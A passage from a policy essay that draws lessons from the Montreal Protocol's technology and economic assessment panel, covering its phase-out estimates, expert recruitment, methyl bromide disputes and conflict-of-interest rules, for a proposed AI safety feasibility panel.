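The date for foam hardly changed. In 1991 the panel still thought foam makers could stop using CFCs by 1994 or 1995 if they could rely on a supply of HCFCs. Most of the gain came from solvents, where some countries were now likely to finish between 1992 and 1994, and from refrigeration, where anyone willing to pay for it could stop earlier. A single date for all CFCs would have hidden these differences between uses.

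The 1991 panel also acknowledged that it did not know whether regulators would approve new propellants for asthma inhalers by 1997, or whether every kind of precision cleaning would have an alternative. It warned governments that some uses might need exemptions, but declined to list them because the technology was changing too quickly.

Parson judged the panel's estimates mostly accurate or a little cautious. The few people who disputed them, he says, were about as likely to call them too cautious as too ambitious. He also reports that by 2002 the treaty had reduced ozone-depleting chemicals by 95 per cent, with companies staying ahead of their legal obligations.

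This record is good but hard to score, because companies have to meet the date once governments turn an estimate into law. Their success shows that the date was feasible, but an earlier one might have been feasible too. An AI panel would learn more about its own accuracy if it also predicted how far developers would get before any deadline took effect.

### What a cost figure compares

In 1989 a separate panel of economists expected the first half of the world's CFC cut to cost little overall, while estimates for the rest varied widely. UNEP's *Report of the Panel for Economic Assessment* (1989) warned that a calculation based on current knowledge might overstate the costs, because new options were appearing so quickly. It also warned against moving too fast, since companies would then have to scrap working equipment. The new chemicals would cost two to five times as much as CFCs, but except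 in some foams, the chemical was only a small part of a product's price.

By 1991 the experts could roughly estimate the cost of a faster phase-out. They thought ending CFC use in refrigeration and air conditioning in 1997 instead of 2000 could cost several billion dollars more. Up to half of the extra cost would come from converting car air conditioners in the United States and Japan.

After governments settled on 1996, *The High Cost Of Cool*, from the free-market advocacy group the Competitive Enterprise Institute, predicted that the phase-out would cost US refrigeration and air conditioning $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion over ten years. That was much more than the panel's estimate, but the two don't necessarily conflict, because the panel had priced a three-year acceleration and the institute priced the whole phase-out. Even so, anyone could have called either figure "the cost of the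 CFC phase-out".

A total cost also may not show who pays. Palmer and Quinn (1981), in *Economic Impact Assessment of a Chlorofluorocarbon Production Cap*, estimated that a limit on US production would cost the economy up to $342 million and shift up to 12 times as much money from CFC users and their customers to other parts of the economy. The limit looked affordable for the country, but it could have put some makers of foam packaging out of business. A panel that finds a measure economically feasible should therefore name who would have to pay and the criterion for deciding whether they can. For example, a three-month test before an AI model's release might cost little in testers' pay but a great deal in delayed sales.

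### Halons

The experts were much less confident about halons, the chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Sheinson, who worked on fire suppression for the US Navy and advised the treaty's halon committee, explains why in *Addressing the Need for Halon Replacement*. A refrigerant needs the right thermodynamic properties, but a halon also has to interfere chemically with the fire, through reactions closely related to those that destroy ozone. A substitute that put out fires equally well might therefore be nearly as bad for the ozone layer.

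In July 1989 the panel's draft found that users could cut halon consumption by 50 to 60 per cent by 1997 if they kept halon for essential uses and managed existing stocks carefully. Going much further might force governments to choose between damage to the ozone layer and a greater risk of fire. By November the experts still could not agree on a timetable, and UNEP printed all three of their opinions. Most thought that conservation and other kinds of fire protection would allow a complete phase-out by 2005. Some thought that a 60 per cent cut within five years was the limit unless new chemicals appeared, and others considered any schedule premature.

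Developed countries stopped producing halons on 1 January 1994, eleven years before the majority's date and two years before they stopped producing CFCs.

One reason is that people had misunderstood where most halon emissions came from. The National Academies' *Regulation of Halon and Halon Replacements* reports that less than 10 per cent came from fighting fires. The rest came from testing, training and accidental discharges. The US fire protection association had even planned to require a full discharge test of every new system that used the most common halon. Users could end much of this waste without finding a substitute. Sheinson recalls that engineers who wanted to avoid halon had faced delays, expensive tests and higher premiums, so many chose halon even where something else would have worked. Computer makers then confirmed that water sprinklers could protect most of their equipment,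 and insurers agreed to offer their best rates to buildings that used other forms of protection.

Governments also found that ending halon production and relying on the existing stock was easier than replacing halons. In 1991 the panel estimated that the halon 1301 already in equipment could keep existing systems running for up to 45 years and supply most essential new uses for up to 30. An airline, for example, could keep its halon extinguishers long after production ended.

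Even so, the halon committee had not explicitly considered any phase-out date earlier than 1997 when governments chose 1994. Sheinson attributes their choice partly to politics. Halons caused at least a tenth of human-caused ozone loss, and a single industry used nearly all of them, so an early ban seemed simple and worthwhile.

The ban caused little disruption. The experts, whose advice UNEP published, found that no request to produce halons in 1994 met the treaty's test for an exemption. But 15 to 20 per cent of the former uses still had no commercial alternative when the National Academies reviewed the subject. The EPA's *Halons Program* page still lists civil aircraft, older military systems and oil and gas exploration among the users of recycled halon. World production of halon 1301 ended only in 2010, according to the fire safety consultancy Jensen Hughes.

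Although the ban succeeded, estimates of the halon stock were not always reliable. Australia and Germany collected less halon for destruction than they had projected from production figures, perhaps because some had leaked or owners had not handed it in.

AI negotiators could use the distinction between ending production and ending use. A developer might be able to add a safeguard to every new model by a certain date but have no way of adding it to models that people have already downloaded. But leaving old models in circulation could be much more dangerous than letting airlines keep their halon, because a fire extinguisher is empty once someone has used it, while people can copy a model's weights as often as they like.

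### Why the estimates changed

Dividing the problem by use helped the panel. CFC-113, the main CFC solvent, had no universal replacement, but the solvents committee found many partial ones, including water, alcohol and manufacturing methods that left nothing to clean. Someone looking for a single replacement would have concluded that industry could not give up CFC-113.

But Rand's researchers had also gone through the uses product by product, so dividing the question can't be the whole explanation. They had asked what existing methods could achieve under US rules, while the ozone experts looked up to 11 years ahead and had another decade of research to draw on. Most of the ozone experts also came from companies that used the chemicals, and they needed solutions for their own factories because the 1987 treaty already required a 50 per cent cut.

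The assessment also spread the solutions it found, because experts compared methods at their meetings and then persuaded others in their industries to adopt them. Parson considers this a basic difference between assessing technology and assessing science. A report on how to clean circuit boards without CFCs may lead other companies to try it, whereas a report on the atmosphere doesn't change the atmosphere.

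Similar cooperation took place outside the panel. Mexico's government and industry worked with the EPA, a group of companies and the telecommunications manufacturer Northern Telecom to phase out CFC solvents. The US Navy and Marine Corps helped the EPA teach halon recycling to experts from Latin America and the Far East. By early 1992 the first multinational companies expected to have removed CFC-113 from all their operations.

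This makes the panel's forecasts harder to check, because companies that learn from an estimate may beat it. If its forecasts then look too pessimistic, the panel's own work may be part of the reason.

### Hindsight and the role of regulation

The ozone treaty succeeded under favorable conditions. The United States had only five CFC producers, governments could measure consumption fairly easily, and chemical companies could hope to profit from the substitutes. Someone who studied an industry without these advantages might have concluded that experts are too optimistic about change.

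Parson rejects the idea that the chemicals were unusually easy to deal with, because the same chemicals had already produced ten years of deadlock and several failed assessments. This shows that favourable conditions were not enough, but it doesn't show that an ozone-style panel would succeed elsewhere. Parson also describes failures under the treaty. When industry participants thought they could block further controls, good experts stayed away and the reports were weak. Participants also held back what they knew when a finding could make or ruin particular firms.

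Halons were a harder test than CFCs because the chemistry was less promising, yet the experts again proved cautious. This does not show that AI developers always exaggerate their difficulties. Halon users needed far less of the chemical than people had thought, and we cannot assume that AI safety will bring a similar surprise.

A sceptic could also argue that regulation caused the fall in CFC consumption and the panel merely described it, and some evidence supports this. Britain halved its consumption between 1986 and 1989, almost ten years ahead of its treaty obligations, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1990). The technology panel did not report until mid-1989, so it can have contributed little to that cut. Part of the 40 per cent fall in world consumption by 1991 must also have happened before the panel's findings could have had much effect.

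The panel did, however, influence the regulation. Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, presented its findings to delegates at a meeting in Nairobi that opened on 28 August 1989. He then used the panel's figure and date to propose a 95 per cent cut in CFC consumption by the end of the century. UNEP's *Final Report* on the meeting records the proposal. The following June, the Parties went slightly further and agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000.

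Most likely, the treaty gave companies a reason to change and the panel helped governments judge how much change they could demand. Measuring the two effects separately would require a similar industry that faced the same cuts without a panel. Comparing 1989 with 1979 can't separate them, because both the law and the method of assessment had changed. A government that copied only the panel, without a binding duty, should not expect the same results.

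### Feasible for whom

The 1989 experts found that developing countries lacked the money and technical knowledge to adopt some of the replacements for CFCs. A small workshop in Kenya might not know that a substitute existed, even if a factory in Germany could replace its CFC equipment in a year. The experts suggested that richer countries could raise funds by charging for CFC use or setting aside a small share of their national income.

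The Parties dealt with the difference by giving developing countries more time and money. Under the 1990 schedule, developing countries had until 2010 to give up CFCs and halons, ten years longer than industrialised countries. Also in 1990, the Parties created the Multilateral Fund to help developing countries pay for the change. The gap in deadlines widened in 1992, when industrialised countries brought their dates forward. Later controls followed a similar pattern. SARDC's *Summary of Montreal Protocol Control Measures*, a table from a southern African research centre, lists a methyl bromide deadline of 2005 for industrialised countries and 2015 for developing countries.

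In 1991 the panel thought that most developing countries, with enough support, could finish five to eight years after the industrialised ones, though they could move just as fast in some uses, such as non-medical aerosols and flexible foam. The main obstacles were administration and a lack of information, so the panel stressed training as well as equipment. It also warned that companies in rich countries might sell surplus CFCs and obsolete machines in poorer ones, which would make the later switch more expensive.

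Giving developing countries an extra ten years did fairly little harm to the ozone layer, because they used a small share of the chemicals. The 1991 assessment measured the harm by adding up, year by year, how far chlorine in the stratosphere would exceed its level in about 1985. Phasing out CFCs, halons and one related solvent three years earlier would reduce this total by 34 per cent. Halving the extra ten years, on top of other measures, would reduce it by only another 3.5 per cent.

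Extra time could be riskier for AI. A small developer may have trouble paying for the same security as a large one, but if its model has the same dangerous abilities, a thief could do as much harm with it. A government can learn little about that potential harm from the number of models a company has produced. Shared testing centres or subsidised security might therefore be safer than a later deadline, at least for the most capable models. A university training a weak model could probably have more time without much danger.

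### A blank estimate sheet

An AI panel could fill in a separate copy of the sheet below for each use and each group of developers, so that an average does not hide the hardest case. The row for minority views follows the example of the halon experts. The panel would complete the last row when the date arrived and publish it even if the estimate was wrong.

| Part of the estimate | What the panel should enter | Entry |
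|---|---|---|
| What to do | The measure, how well it must work, and the starting point for any percentage | |
| In which use | The type of model, what people use it for, and whether they can download it | |
| By what date | The earliest realistic date, and a later one that the panel is nearly sure of | |
| At what cost | Money, staff and delay, compared with a named alternative | |
| Who has to do it | Who does the work, who pays, and how the panel decided that they can afford it | |
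| On what assumptions | Every method or supply that does not exist yet, and what remains possible without it | |
| Minority views | Other dates or costs that members proposed, with their reasons | |
| What happened | The actual date and cost, and the reason for any difference | |

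## Recruiting experts from the companies to be regulated

Filling in such a sheet takes engineers who have tried to build what is being assessed, and most of them work for the companies that a new rule would restrict. Lending them out is expensive. UNEP's *Report of the Task Force on Continuing TEAP Legacy* (2007) estimates that the ozone panel's work took more than 4,000 working days a year, worth about $2.6 million including travel. Employers and other sponsors covered most of the cost.

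Lending their best engineers was probably a bigger sacrifice for companies than the money. Parson points out in Issues in Science and Technology that these engineers are among a company's main advantages over its rivals, and that few managers want to lend them to a body that may help governments restrict the company. Some companies take part anyway because staying away would look bad, but their advice is then usually too hedged to be useful or just defends what they already do.

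Carvalho (1998), who co-chaired the technology panel, recalls in *Technology Assessment for the Montreal Protocol* that the treaty's drafters knew its first limits might prove much easier to meet than industry "believed or acknowledged". This phrase covers two problems, because an engineer may not know about a substitute, or may know about it and keep quiet because the employer wants a later deadline. Bringing together engineers from several companies helps with the first problem, but it helps with the second only if somebody else in the room knows enough to object and has a reason to.

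### Parson's three conditions

Parson attributes the ozone panel's success to three conditions:

- The problems were hard enough that a group from several companies could do more than any one company, and narrow enough that the organisers could tell whose expertise they needed.
- The experts understood one another's work well enough to spot a weak claim, and their employers wanted different outcomes.
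- The employers stood to gain from the work, but not so much from any particular finding that their experts spent the meetings manoeuvring for advantage.

Stephen Andersen, who set up the first technology panel with Victor Buxton of Canada, gives an example of joint problem-solving in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Susan Solomon and Stephen Andersen on Saving the Ozone Layer* (2021). Engineers from military and communications suppliers, some of whom had first met on a committee, invented a way to solder circuit boards without leaving residue, so factories that adopted it no longer needed a cleaning solvent. The inventors patented the method and then let anyone use it for free.

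The experts' employers had different interests because some sold CFC substitutes and others had to buy them. A company with a new refrigerant wanted CFCs phased out quickly, while a refrigerator maker would lose money if the change came before its factory was ready. Each could question the other's claims about how well the new refrigerant worked. Parson admits that a group with a wider range of skills can solve more problems but has fewer people able to check any one claim.

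Companies took part mainly to get help with the treaty's 50 per cent cut, but they also learned which substitutes were doing well and where they might find new customers. Andersen says most of the engineers would call the work the best part of their lives, since their employers would never otherwise have let them work with competitors' engineers.

### Who sat on the committees

The panel's organisers had to work quickly in late 1988, and governments left them largely free to choose the experts. Companies sent engineers rather than the executives who dealt with governments. Susan Solomon, an atmospheric chemist who worked on the treaty's scientific assessments, describes them in the same interview as "a bunch of guys with slide rules". The experts worked in small groups organised by how the chemicals were used, and could consider new methods before they were published in scientific journals.

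Meetings like these can worry company lawyers, because antitrust law forbids competitors from fixing prices or agreeing to hold back products. Parson notes that the ozone groups had antitrust protection, and he expected that a similar body for climate change would need government sponsorship to get the same protection.

Companies that used the chemicals supplied most of the first experts, but by UNEP's count, 47 per cent of the people who contributed between 1989 and early 2007 came from industry. Another 23 per cent came from governments and 9 per cent from universities.

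Parson and Andersen describe the recruiting differently. Parson writes that the organisers chose people whose material interests diverged. Andersen says that he and Buxton recruited from organisations already committed to protecting the ozone layer, without looking for a balance of interests. They thought that anyone with a stake in opposing a new alternative would become an "internal critic".

Both accounts could be right, since two companies can be equally keen to give up CFCs and still back rival replacements. But a panel of people committed to the goal may be too optimistic, and a government that doubts the goal can easily dismiss its findings. Any such bias did little harm in the ozone case, because the estimates proved so cautious.

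### Why the panel first excluded CFC producers

In 1989 and 1990, the panel and its committees excluded anyone who worked for a CFC producer. Negotiators distrusted these companies after years of obstruction, though the decision was contentious. The panel later invited the producers' employees to join, once the companies supported further cuts and were developing alternatives. Gareau (2010), in *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out*, writes that producers could sit on the committees, but according to the panel's own history this was true only after the initial exclusion ended.

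By then the largest producers stood to gain from a phase-out. DuPont had proposed in 1988 to end its remaining CFC production by 2000, and it was patenting ways to make HCFCs. Gareau, a sociologist who is sceptical of the treaty's reputation, reports that the substitutes earned the big producers returns up to ten times as high as CFCs did.

The first assessment seems to have lost little by excluding CFC producers, because the engineers who used CFCs could judge whether their own products worked without the chemicals. Including the producers later did not make the panel more cautious. The panel made a bolder estimate in 1991 than it had the first time, although the substitutes had also improved by then.

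The Parties never again excluded the makers of a newly controlled chemical. That policy worked much less well for methyl bromide.

### The methyl bromide committee

The companies that made methyl bromide, in the United States, France and Israel, had no plans to sell a replacement. Jonathan Banks, who co-chaired the committee on the chemical, observed that they therefore had no business interest in alternatives. These companies had members on the committee from the start. The committee had 65 members, more than three times as many as today's guideline suggests.

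Gareau, relying largely on Parson's later book, describes a bitter first assessment. Manufacturers and many users fought to have the 1994 report conclude that no alternatives existed. Members accused one another of bad faith, and the manufacturers attacked the report when it came out.

| Date | What the committee reported |
|---|---|
| 1994 | Alternatives exist for a number of uses; less than 10% of 1991 use has no viable alternative ready |
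| 1995 | Majority: a 50% cut is feasible by 2001. Minority: either a complete phase-out or a cut of only a few per cent by then |
| 1995, before the Parties met | A 25% cut in 2005 and a complete phase-out by 2011 are possible, at a cost of up to $327 million |
| 1997 | A 75% cut is possible in both industrialised and developing countries |
| 1998 | Alternatives exist for 95% of uses, and no crop needs the chemical |

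The 1994 report was so vague that a minister could have read it as meaning that farmers would soon be able to give up more than 90 per cent of their methyl bromide. A year later, most of the committee thought they could give up only half by 2001. The figures can't be read as a single trend, because the 1994 and 1998 findings concern whether an alternative existed, while the others concern how much users could cut.

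The technology panel recommended a smaller committee and wanted to assess experts by whether they represented companies that sold alternatives. Both sides kept using doubts about the committee's legitimacy for political ends. Banks, quoted by UNEP, later said that "aggressive business interests" had tried to dominate the debate, and that the Parties had supported restructuring the committee to restore its objectivity.

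The manufacturers called the 75 per cent estimate too optimistic and said it reflected political pressure from the United States. They had some reason to suspect this, because US law then required an end to methyl bromide by 2001, earlier than the treaty did, and American farmers stood to lose if foreign competitors could keep using it. The committee replied that the industry was defending the status quo instead of developing alternatives. The manufacturers could also have objected to the proposed test for members, since a company that sells a rival fumigant has its own reason to call methyl bromide replaceable.

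The methyl bromide committee seems to have differed from those for CFCs and halons in more than its membership. Gareau says it began under virtually the same conditions, except that it included producers with nothing to gain from alternatives. But in 1994 the treaty required only a freeze on methyl bromide, which put much less pressure on users than CFC users had felt, although American farmers also faced a national deadline. Many users sided with the manufacturers, so barring the manufacturers would not have ended the dispute. A strawberry grower in California worried about losing sales to other regions, and governments later exempted many such growers from the phase-out.

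Working for an affected company does not always make an expert obstructive. Some members of the medical committee worked for drug companies that made CFC inhalers, and its chairs found them "remarkably independent". The chairs were judging their own committee, but they had no obvious reason to praise its members so strongly.

### Why AI developers are harder to recruit

An AI panel could not easily exclude producers, as the ozone panel did in 1989. DuPont made CFCs, but refrigerator companies had to redesign the refrigerators, so the ozone panel could leave out DuPont and still find people who knew what was feasible. AI developers make the models and also have to build the safeguards, so a panel without their staff would lose many of the people who know how long the work takes.

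Some AI problems are well suited to joint work, such as protecting a model's weights from a foreign intelligence service or noticing a user who splits a dangerous request into several harmless-looking ones. No developer sees every attack, so each could learn from the others. The question "How can developers make AI safe?" would be far too broad for a group of 20 people.

Parson's proposal for climate change left out gas turbines and solar cells, because a company with a more efficient design could win the market. Much of what AI developers know about training their best models could give them a similar advantage. If a safety method also makes a model more capable, its inventor will want to keep it secret. Security would probably be an easier subject for a panel to start with.

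Only a few companies develop the leading models, and a strict rule would cost them all money. They might all give pessimistic estimates that nobody on the panel could contradict. Rivalry could help, because a developer that has already installed a safeguard has a reason to say it is feasible. But that developer also gains if the rule delays a competitor, so the panel would have to check whether the safeguard works on other companies' models.

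AI developers often pay their staff partly in company shares, which makes conflicts of interest worse. An engineer could gain or lose a lot of money from one finding about release dates. An engineer at an electronics company in 1989 stood to gain or lose much less from a report about solvents. Disclosure and recusal can help, but a panel that excluded every shareholder might have few members who had worked on a leading model.

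Developers also keep unreleased models secret. The International Center for Law & Economics notes that a joint safety evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 covered only models that were already public. A panel judging what developers can do next year needs to know about models that outsiders have not seen. Independent assessors working inside the companies might provide some of that information.

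### Who could play the part of the CFC users

The table lists groups that might check developers' claims. No AI panel has tried this, so each group's likely interests are inferred from how it earns its money.

| Group | What it knows | What it probably wants | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud customers that build products on AI models | Whether a product still works once a safeguard is in place | Reliable models without delays or higher prices | Knows little about how developers build safeguards |
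| Insurers | What failures cost | Fewer and smaller claims | Has a short record of AI losses to work from |
| Security firms | How attackers break in and what defences cost | More demand for their products | May exaggerate what those products can do |
| Evaluators | How long tests take and what access they require | More testing | Often depends on developers for access or income |
| Chip makers | How much computation customers can run and how to measure it | More chip sales | Has a reason to oppose limits on training |
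| Smaller developers | How to train models and build safeguards on a small budget | Rules they can afford | May call a measure impossible when it is only too expensive for them |

None of these groups closely matches the CFC users. Cloud customers have the most similar interests, because they need the product and would suffer if developers had to change it too quickly. A bank that uses a model to answer customers could tell the panel whether a new filter blocks ordinary questions about loans, but not how long the filter took to build.

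Smaller developers have the closest expertise. Security firms and evaluators are more like the companies that sold CFC substitutes, because a new rule would bring them business. Insurers could be more useful for getting a safeguard adopted than for judging it, as they were when they offered their best rates to buildings protected without halon.

A working group on the theft of model weights might therefore have 20 members, with no more than six from the leading developers and no two from the same company. The rest could come from security firms, smaller developers, cloud customers, universities and governments. Someone from outside the leading developers should chair it. These numbers are only a suggestion, but a group like this would include people who know how the systems work and people who would notice when an answer was convenient for the developers.

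### What would make developers take part

Unlike the CFC users, AI developers face no international deadline, though they have some legal duties, such as those in the EU's AI Act. American policy has also been hard to predict. In June 2026, PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* reported that a proposed government system for vetting models had left some in the industry longing for Biden-style regulation.

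Parson thought the prospect of regulation could be enough to get companies to take part, if they took it seriously, and that the first rules could be modest. By that standard, AI developers already have a reason to take part. They have less reason to be candid, because a company that still hopes to stop a rule may send someone to argue against it instead of an engineer who could help meet it.

Developers might also want the panel to address their fear of adopting costly safeguards alone. Parson describes industries in which the first company to adopt a costly measure loses business to the rest, though all of them could adopt it together at little cost. Some AI companies seem to see their position this way. According to Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication, Anthropic has said it expects it would slow or pause development if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In September 2026,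 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks (Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026)). A finding that every developer could install a safeguard by the same date would be valuable to companies in this position.

But Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, refused to join the push to pace AI development, citing legal liability and competition (Constantin, 2026, *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence*). One large holdout can make a voluntary arrangement unattractive to other companies. A binding duty would give Meta the same reason as its rivals to send engineers to the panel.

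Current AI regulation is therefore probably strong enough to get companies to send experts to the panel, but too weak to get their best people and honest estimates. Before convening the panel, governments could improve both by adopting a modest requirement with a deadline, as they did with CFCs.

### Antitrust law and AI safety work

Even willing developers may hesitate to meet. According to Just Security, which covers law and national security, in-house lawyers often can't approve direct contact between security researchers at different companies because the law is too unclear. Getting approval is even harder for smaller startups, which have less money for legal reviews.

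The lawyers have reason to be careful. In April 2026 the acting head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division warned companies about sharing information and collaborating unlawfully (Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026)). In September a lawsuit alleged that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google had illegally agreed to slow AI development, harming paying subscribers (Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)).

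The US antitrust agencies last issued general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2000 and were still revising them in July 2026 (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *The Prompt*, 2026). The 2000 guidelines presumed that many collaborations were lawful if the participants together held no more than 20 per cent of the market (ITIF, *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission*, 2026). This presumption would be little help to a group containing most of the leading AI developers. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which had once warned about the cost of giving up CFCs, asked the agencies to include a safe harbour for work on AI safety and cybersecurity, meaning a set of conditions under which companies would know they were acting legally.

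Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed an exemption in the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would let companies share information about serious AI security risks, such as the theft of a model or its use to develop biological weapons. Companies could also agree to delay a model if they first notified the Justice Department in writing. A company that was sued would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and almost entirely for security.

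The bill would probably protect much of what engineers on a feasibility panel would discuss, but not the sharing of "price or cost information". The engineers could compare ways of building a safeguard, but they might break the law by comparing what each company had spent on it. The panel needs those figures to judge economic feasibility. Its staff could collect them from each company in confidence and show members only a range, though with so few developers even a range might reveal something about a company's spending.

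Any antitrust exemption faces strong opposition. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

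In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), almost none of the antitrust specialists wanted Congress to write a special exemption, but most saw value in advice from the agencies. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. One pointed out that industries have long used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition.

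A feasibility panel should be easier to defend under antitrust law than an agreement to slow down, because its members would estimate what is possible and governments would decide what to require. The panel could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter before it first meets, and have a government lawyer attend any meeting that includes rival developers. It would need similar assurances from the EU and other authorities, since the letter would not bind them. These assurances would not prevent a customer in the United States from suing.

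## Rules for conflicts of interest

Antitrust clearance would let engineers from rival developers meet, but it would not stop an engineer from skewing an estimate to suit their employer. Choosing members whose employers have different interests reduces that risk. The ozone treaty also has written rules on what its experts must reveal about themselves and when they must stay out of a discussion. The Parties adopted the first version in 1996 and expanded it in 2006 and 2012.

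### How the rules grew

The 1996 code of conduct followed a report by an informal advisory group on how the technology panel was organised. In the text of the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VIII/19*, the Parties approved the code without giving a reason. The quarrels on the methyl bromide committee plausibly prompted it, but this is a guess.

The code, reproduced in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex V*, relied on the experts' honesty. Every year they had to disclose any business or financial interest in the chemicals or their substitutes that might cast doubt on their objectivity. They also had to name any company that paid for their participation. But the code did not define a conflict of interest, and each member was responsible for applying it.

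Canada proposed more detailed guidelines in 2005, and the Parties debated them the following year. In July 2006 Switzerland warned that limits on experts' interests would shrink the pool of people able to answer governments' questions, and suggested balancing the interests instead. The technology panel told delegates that employers' growing reluctance to pay for their staff to take part was a bigger problem. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that some delegates wanted members to decide for themselves when to step aside, while others wanted the committee chairs to oversee those decisions.

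Canada's motive is not clear from these debates, but a lot depended on experts' judgments by then. The methyl bromide committee was reviewing 90 requests to keep using the chemical in 2007 and 2008, totalling more than 9,600 tonnes. At the Parties' meeting later that year, the United States accused the committee of exceeding its mandate. Every government that challenged the committee's recommendations was allowed more methyl bromide for some uses than the committee had advised.

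At the same meeting, some delegates feared that a long list of interests would keep many existing members out of parts of the work, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. The Parties settled on an "illustrative" list and defined a conflict narrowly. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XVIII/19*, a conflict arose only if an interest "would influence" the expert's work. This is very hard to prove because nobody can know what the expert would have concluded without the interest.

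The 2006 rules gave little guidance on what to do if a member refused to step aside. In 2011 the Parties asked the panel to revise its draft guidelines on recusal (excluding an expert from particular work because of a conflict) and to look at how other international bodies handled it. The preamble of the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIV/8* mentions two models, the climate panel's new conflict-of-interest committee and a procedure adopted by the experts who review chemicals under the Stockholm Convention, a treaty on long-lasting pollutants. Delegates worked on a draft in Bangkok in July 2012, and the Parties adopted the current rules later that year.

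| | 1996 | 2006 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a conflict | No definition | An interest that "would influence" the expert's work | A current interest that a reasonable person would think impairs objectivity or gives an unfair advantage |
| When members disclose | Yearly | Yearly | Yearly, and within 30 days of a change |
| Who can exclude a member from a topic | No procedure | Chairs can ask the member to stand aside | Committee chairs, or three-quarters of the technology panel |
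| What the panel must publish | Nothing | Members' interests, and each year's conflicts and how it resolved them | Nothing |

As the last row shows, the rules took a step backwards in 2012, when they stopped requiring the panel to report which conflicts arose and what it did about them. The Secretariat still posts members' declarations on its website.

### The present procedure

An expert must agree in writing to follow the guidelines before serving. The annex to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* then lists examples of what members should disclose:

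- patents and other ownership of a substance, technology or process that the panel will consider
- shares or bonds in an organisation with an interest in the work, except through funds whose holdings the expert does not choose
- jobs, consultancies and directorships, paid or unpaid, in any organisation with such an interest
- advice to a government on important matters under the treaty, or help in developing its policy positions
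- paid research, fellowships or grants for work on a proposed use of a controlled substance or on an alternative to it

The first three items also cover the expert's partner and dependants. Members must say who funds their participation, whether or not the funder is a company. In a declaration that the UNEP Ozone Secretariat published in 2025, Omar Abdelaziz, a co-chair of the refrigeration committee, describes his post at the American University in Cairo, the courses he teaches and the research he does there.

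A member may withhold details of an interest if revealing them would harm national security, a court case, future patent rights or commercial confidentiality. But the member must declare that details have been withheld and stay out of all discussions and decisions on related topics.

A disclosed interest is a conflict only if a reasonable person would think that it significantly impairs the expert's objectivity or gives someone an unfair advantage, or that it appears to do either. A strong opinion is not a conflict, so an engineer who has argued for 20 years that a refrigerant is too flammable may still assess it. An engineer who holds the patent on the refrigerant's main competitor might have to stand aside.

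Members must declare employment by an interested company, but it does not by itself disqualify them. Under the guidelines, members are expected to have different affiliations, which need only be balanced as far as possible.

If someone questions a member's interest, the member and the chairs first try to settle the matter between themselves. Either side can get confidential advice from a body consisting of the President of the Meeting of the Parties and the co-chairs of the Parties' working group. If the member and the chairs cannot agree, the panel can ask the head of the Secretariat to choose an outside mediator. A member can be excluded from a topic only after these attempts to reach agreement. Two committee chairs can exclude an ordinary member of their committee, but if the member appeals, the exclusion needs the support of three-quarters of the technology panel. Excluding a member of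 the technology panel requires the same majority. In both cases, the person concerned cannot vote and must leave the discussion.

Recusal can bar a member from both discussions and decisions on a topic, bar them only from the decisions, or set some other limit that suits the case. Even a fully recused member may answer the other experts' questions.

### Weak points

The whole system depends on what members write on the form. The Convention on Biological Diversity, which has used a similar test for its expert groups since 2018, has had trouble with its forms. Its *Report on the implementation of the procedure for avoiding or managing conflicts* (2024) says that the secretariat had no way to check whether the forms were complete or accurate, and that a few nominations arrived without a form.

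In one case, an expert on risk assessment did not declare his link to a research body that had nominated him and was running a project relevant to the group's work. The nomination letter mentioned the link, but he joined the group anyway. A civil society organisation noticed the problem and asked for his declaration form. It and several other organisations then made a formal complaint, and the group's chair reached an understanding with them and the expert on how to handle any conflict. This suggests that outsiders can catch what officials miss, but only if they can see the declarations. An AI panel should publish them and have its staff check them against public records, such as patents and company filings.

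Members of the technology panel also judge one another's conflicts of interest. In a panel of 20, excluding someone from a topic takes 15 of the other 19 votes, so five sympathetic colleagues can prevent it. Dismissing that person from the panel takes fewer votes, a two-thirds majority or 14 of 20, although a dismissed member can appeal to the Parties. People who have worked together unpaid for years may hesitate to use either power. The outsiders on the advisory body are diplomats who help run the negotiations that the panel's findings will affect. For an AI panel, a retired judge or an ethics officer from another international body would be a safer choice.

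The rules cover only current interests. A pending job application counts, but the mere possibility of applying for a job does not. Past interests don't count if they have expired and cannot reasonably affect the expert's present judgment. That wording leaves some room to question an engineer who left a company last month, but the rules set no waiting period, and the disclosure list mentions only current jobs. AI researchers often move between developers, testing organisations and government institutes, so this gap would matter more for them than it did for most foam chemists. The panel could require members to disclose every employer of the past two years and any talks about a new job, without automatically disqualifying anyone for either.

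Finally, because the meetings are closed to observers, nobody outside the panel can tell whether a recused member kept quiet. Closing the meetings makes sense, because an engineer is more likely to admit that a safeguard failed if competitors' lobbyists and journalists are not listening. But the panel could keep its meetings closed and still list, at the end of each report, who was recused, from which question and why. The 2006 rules required something close to this.

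### Would stricter rules drive away the experts?

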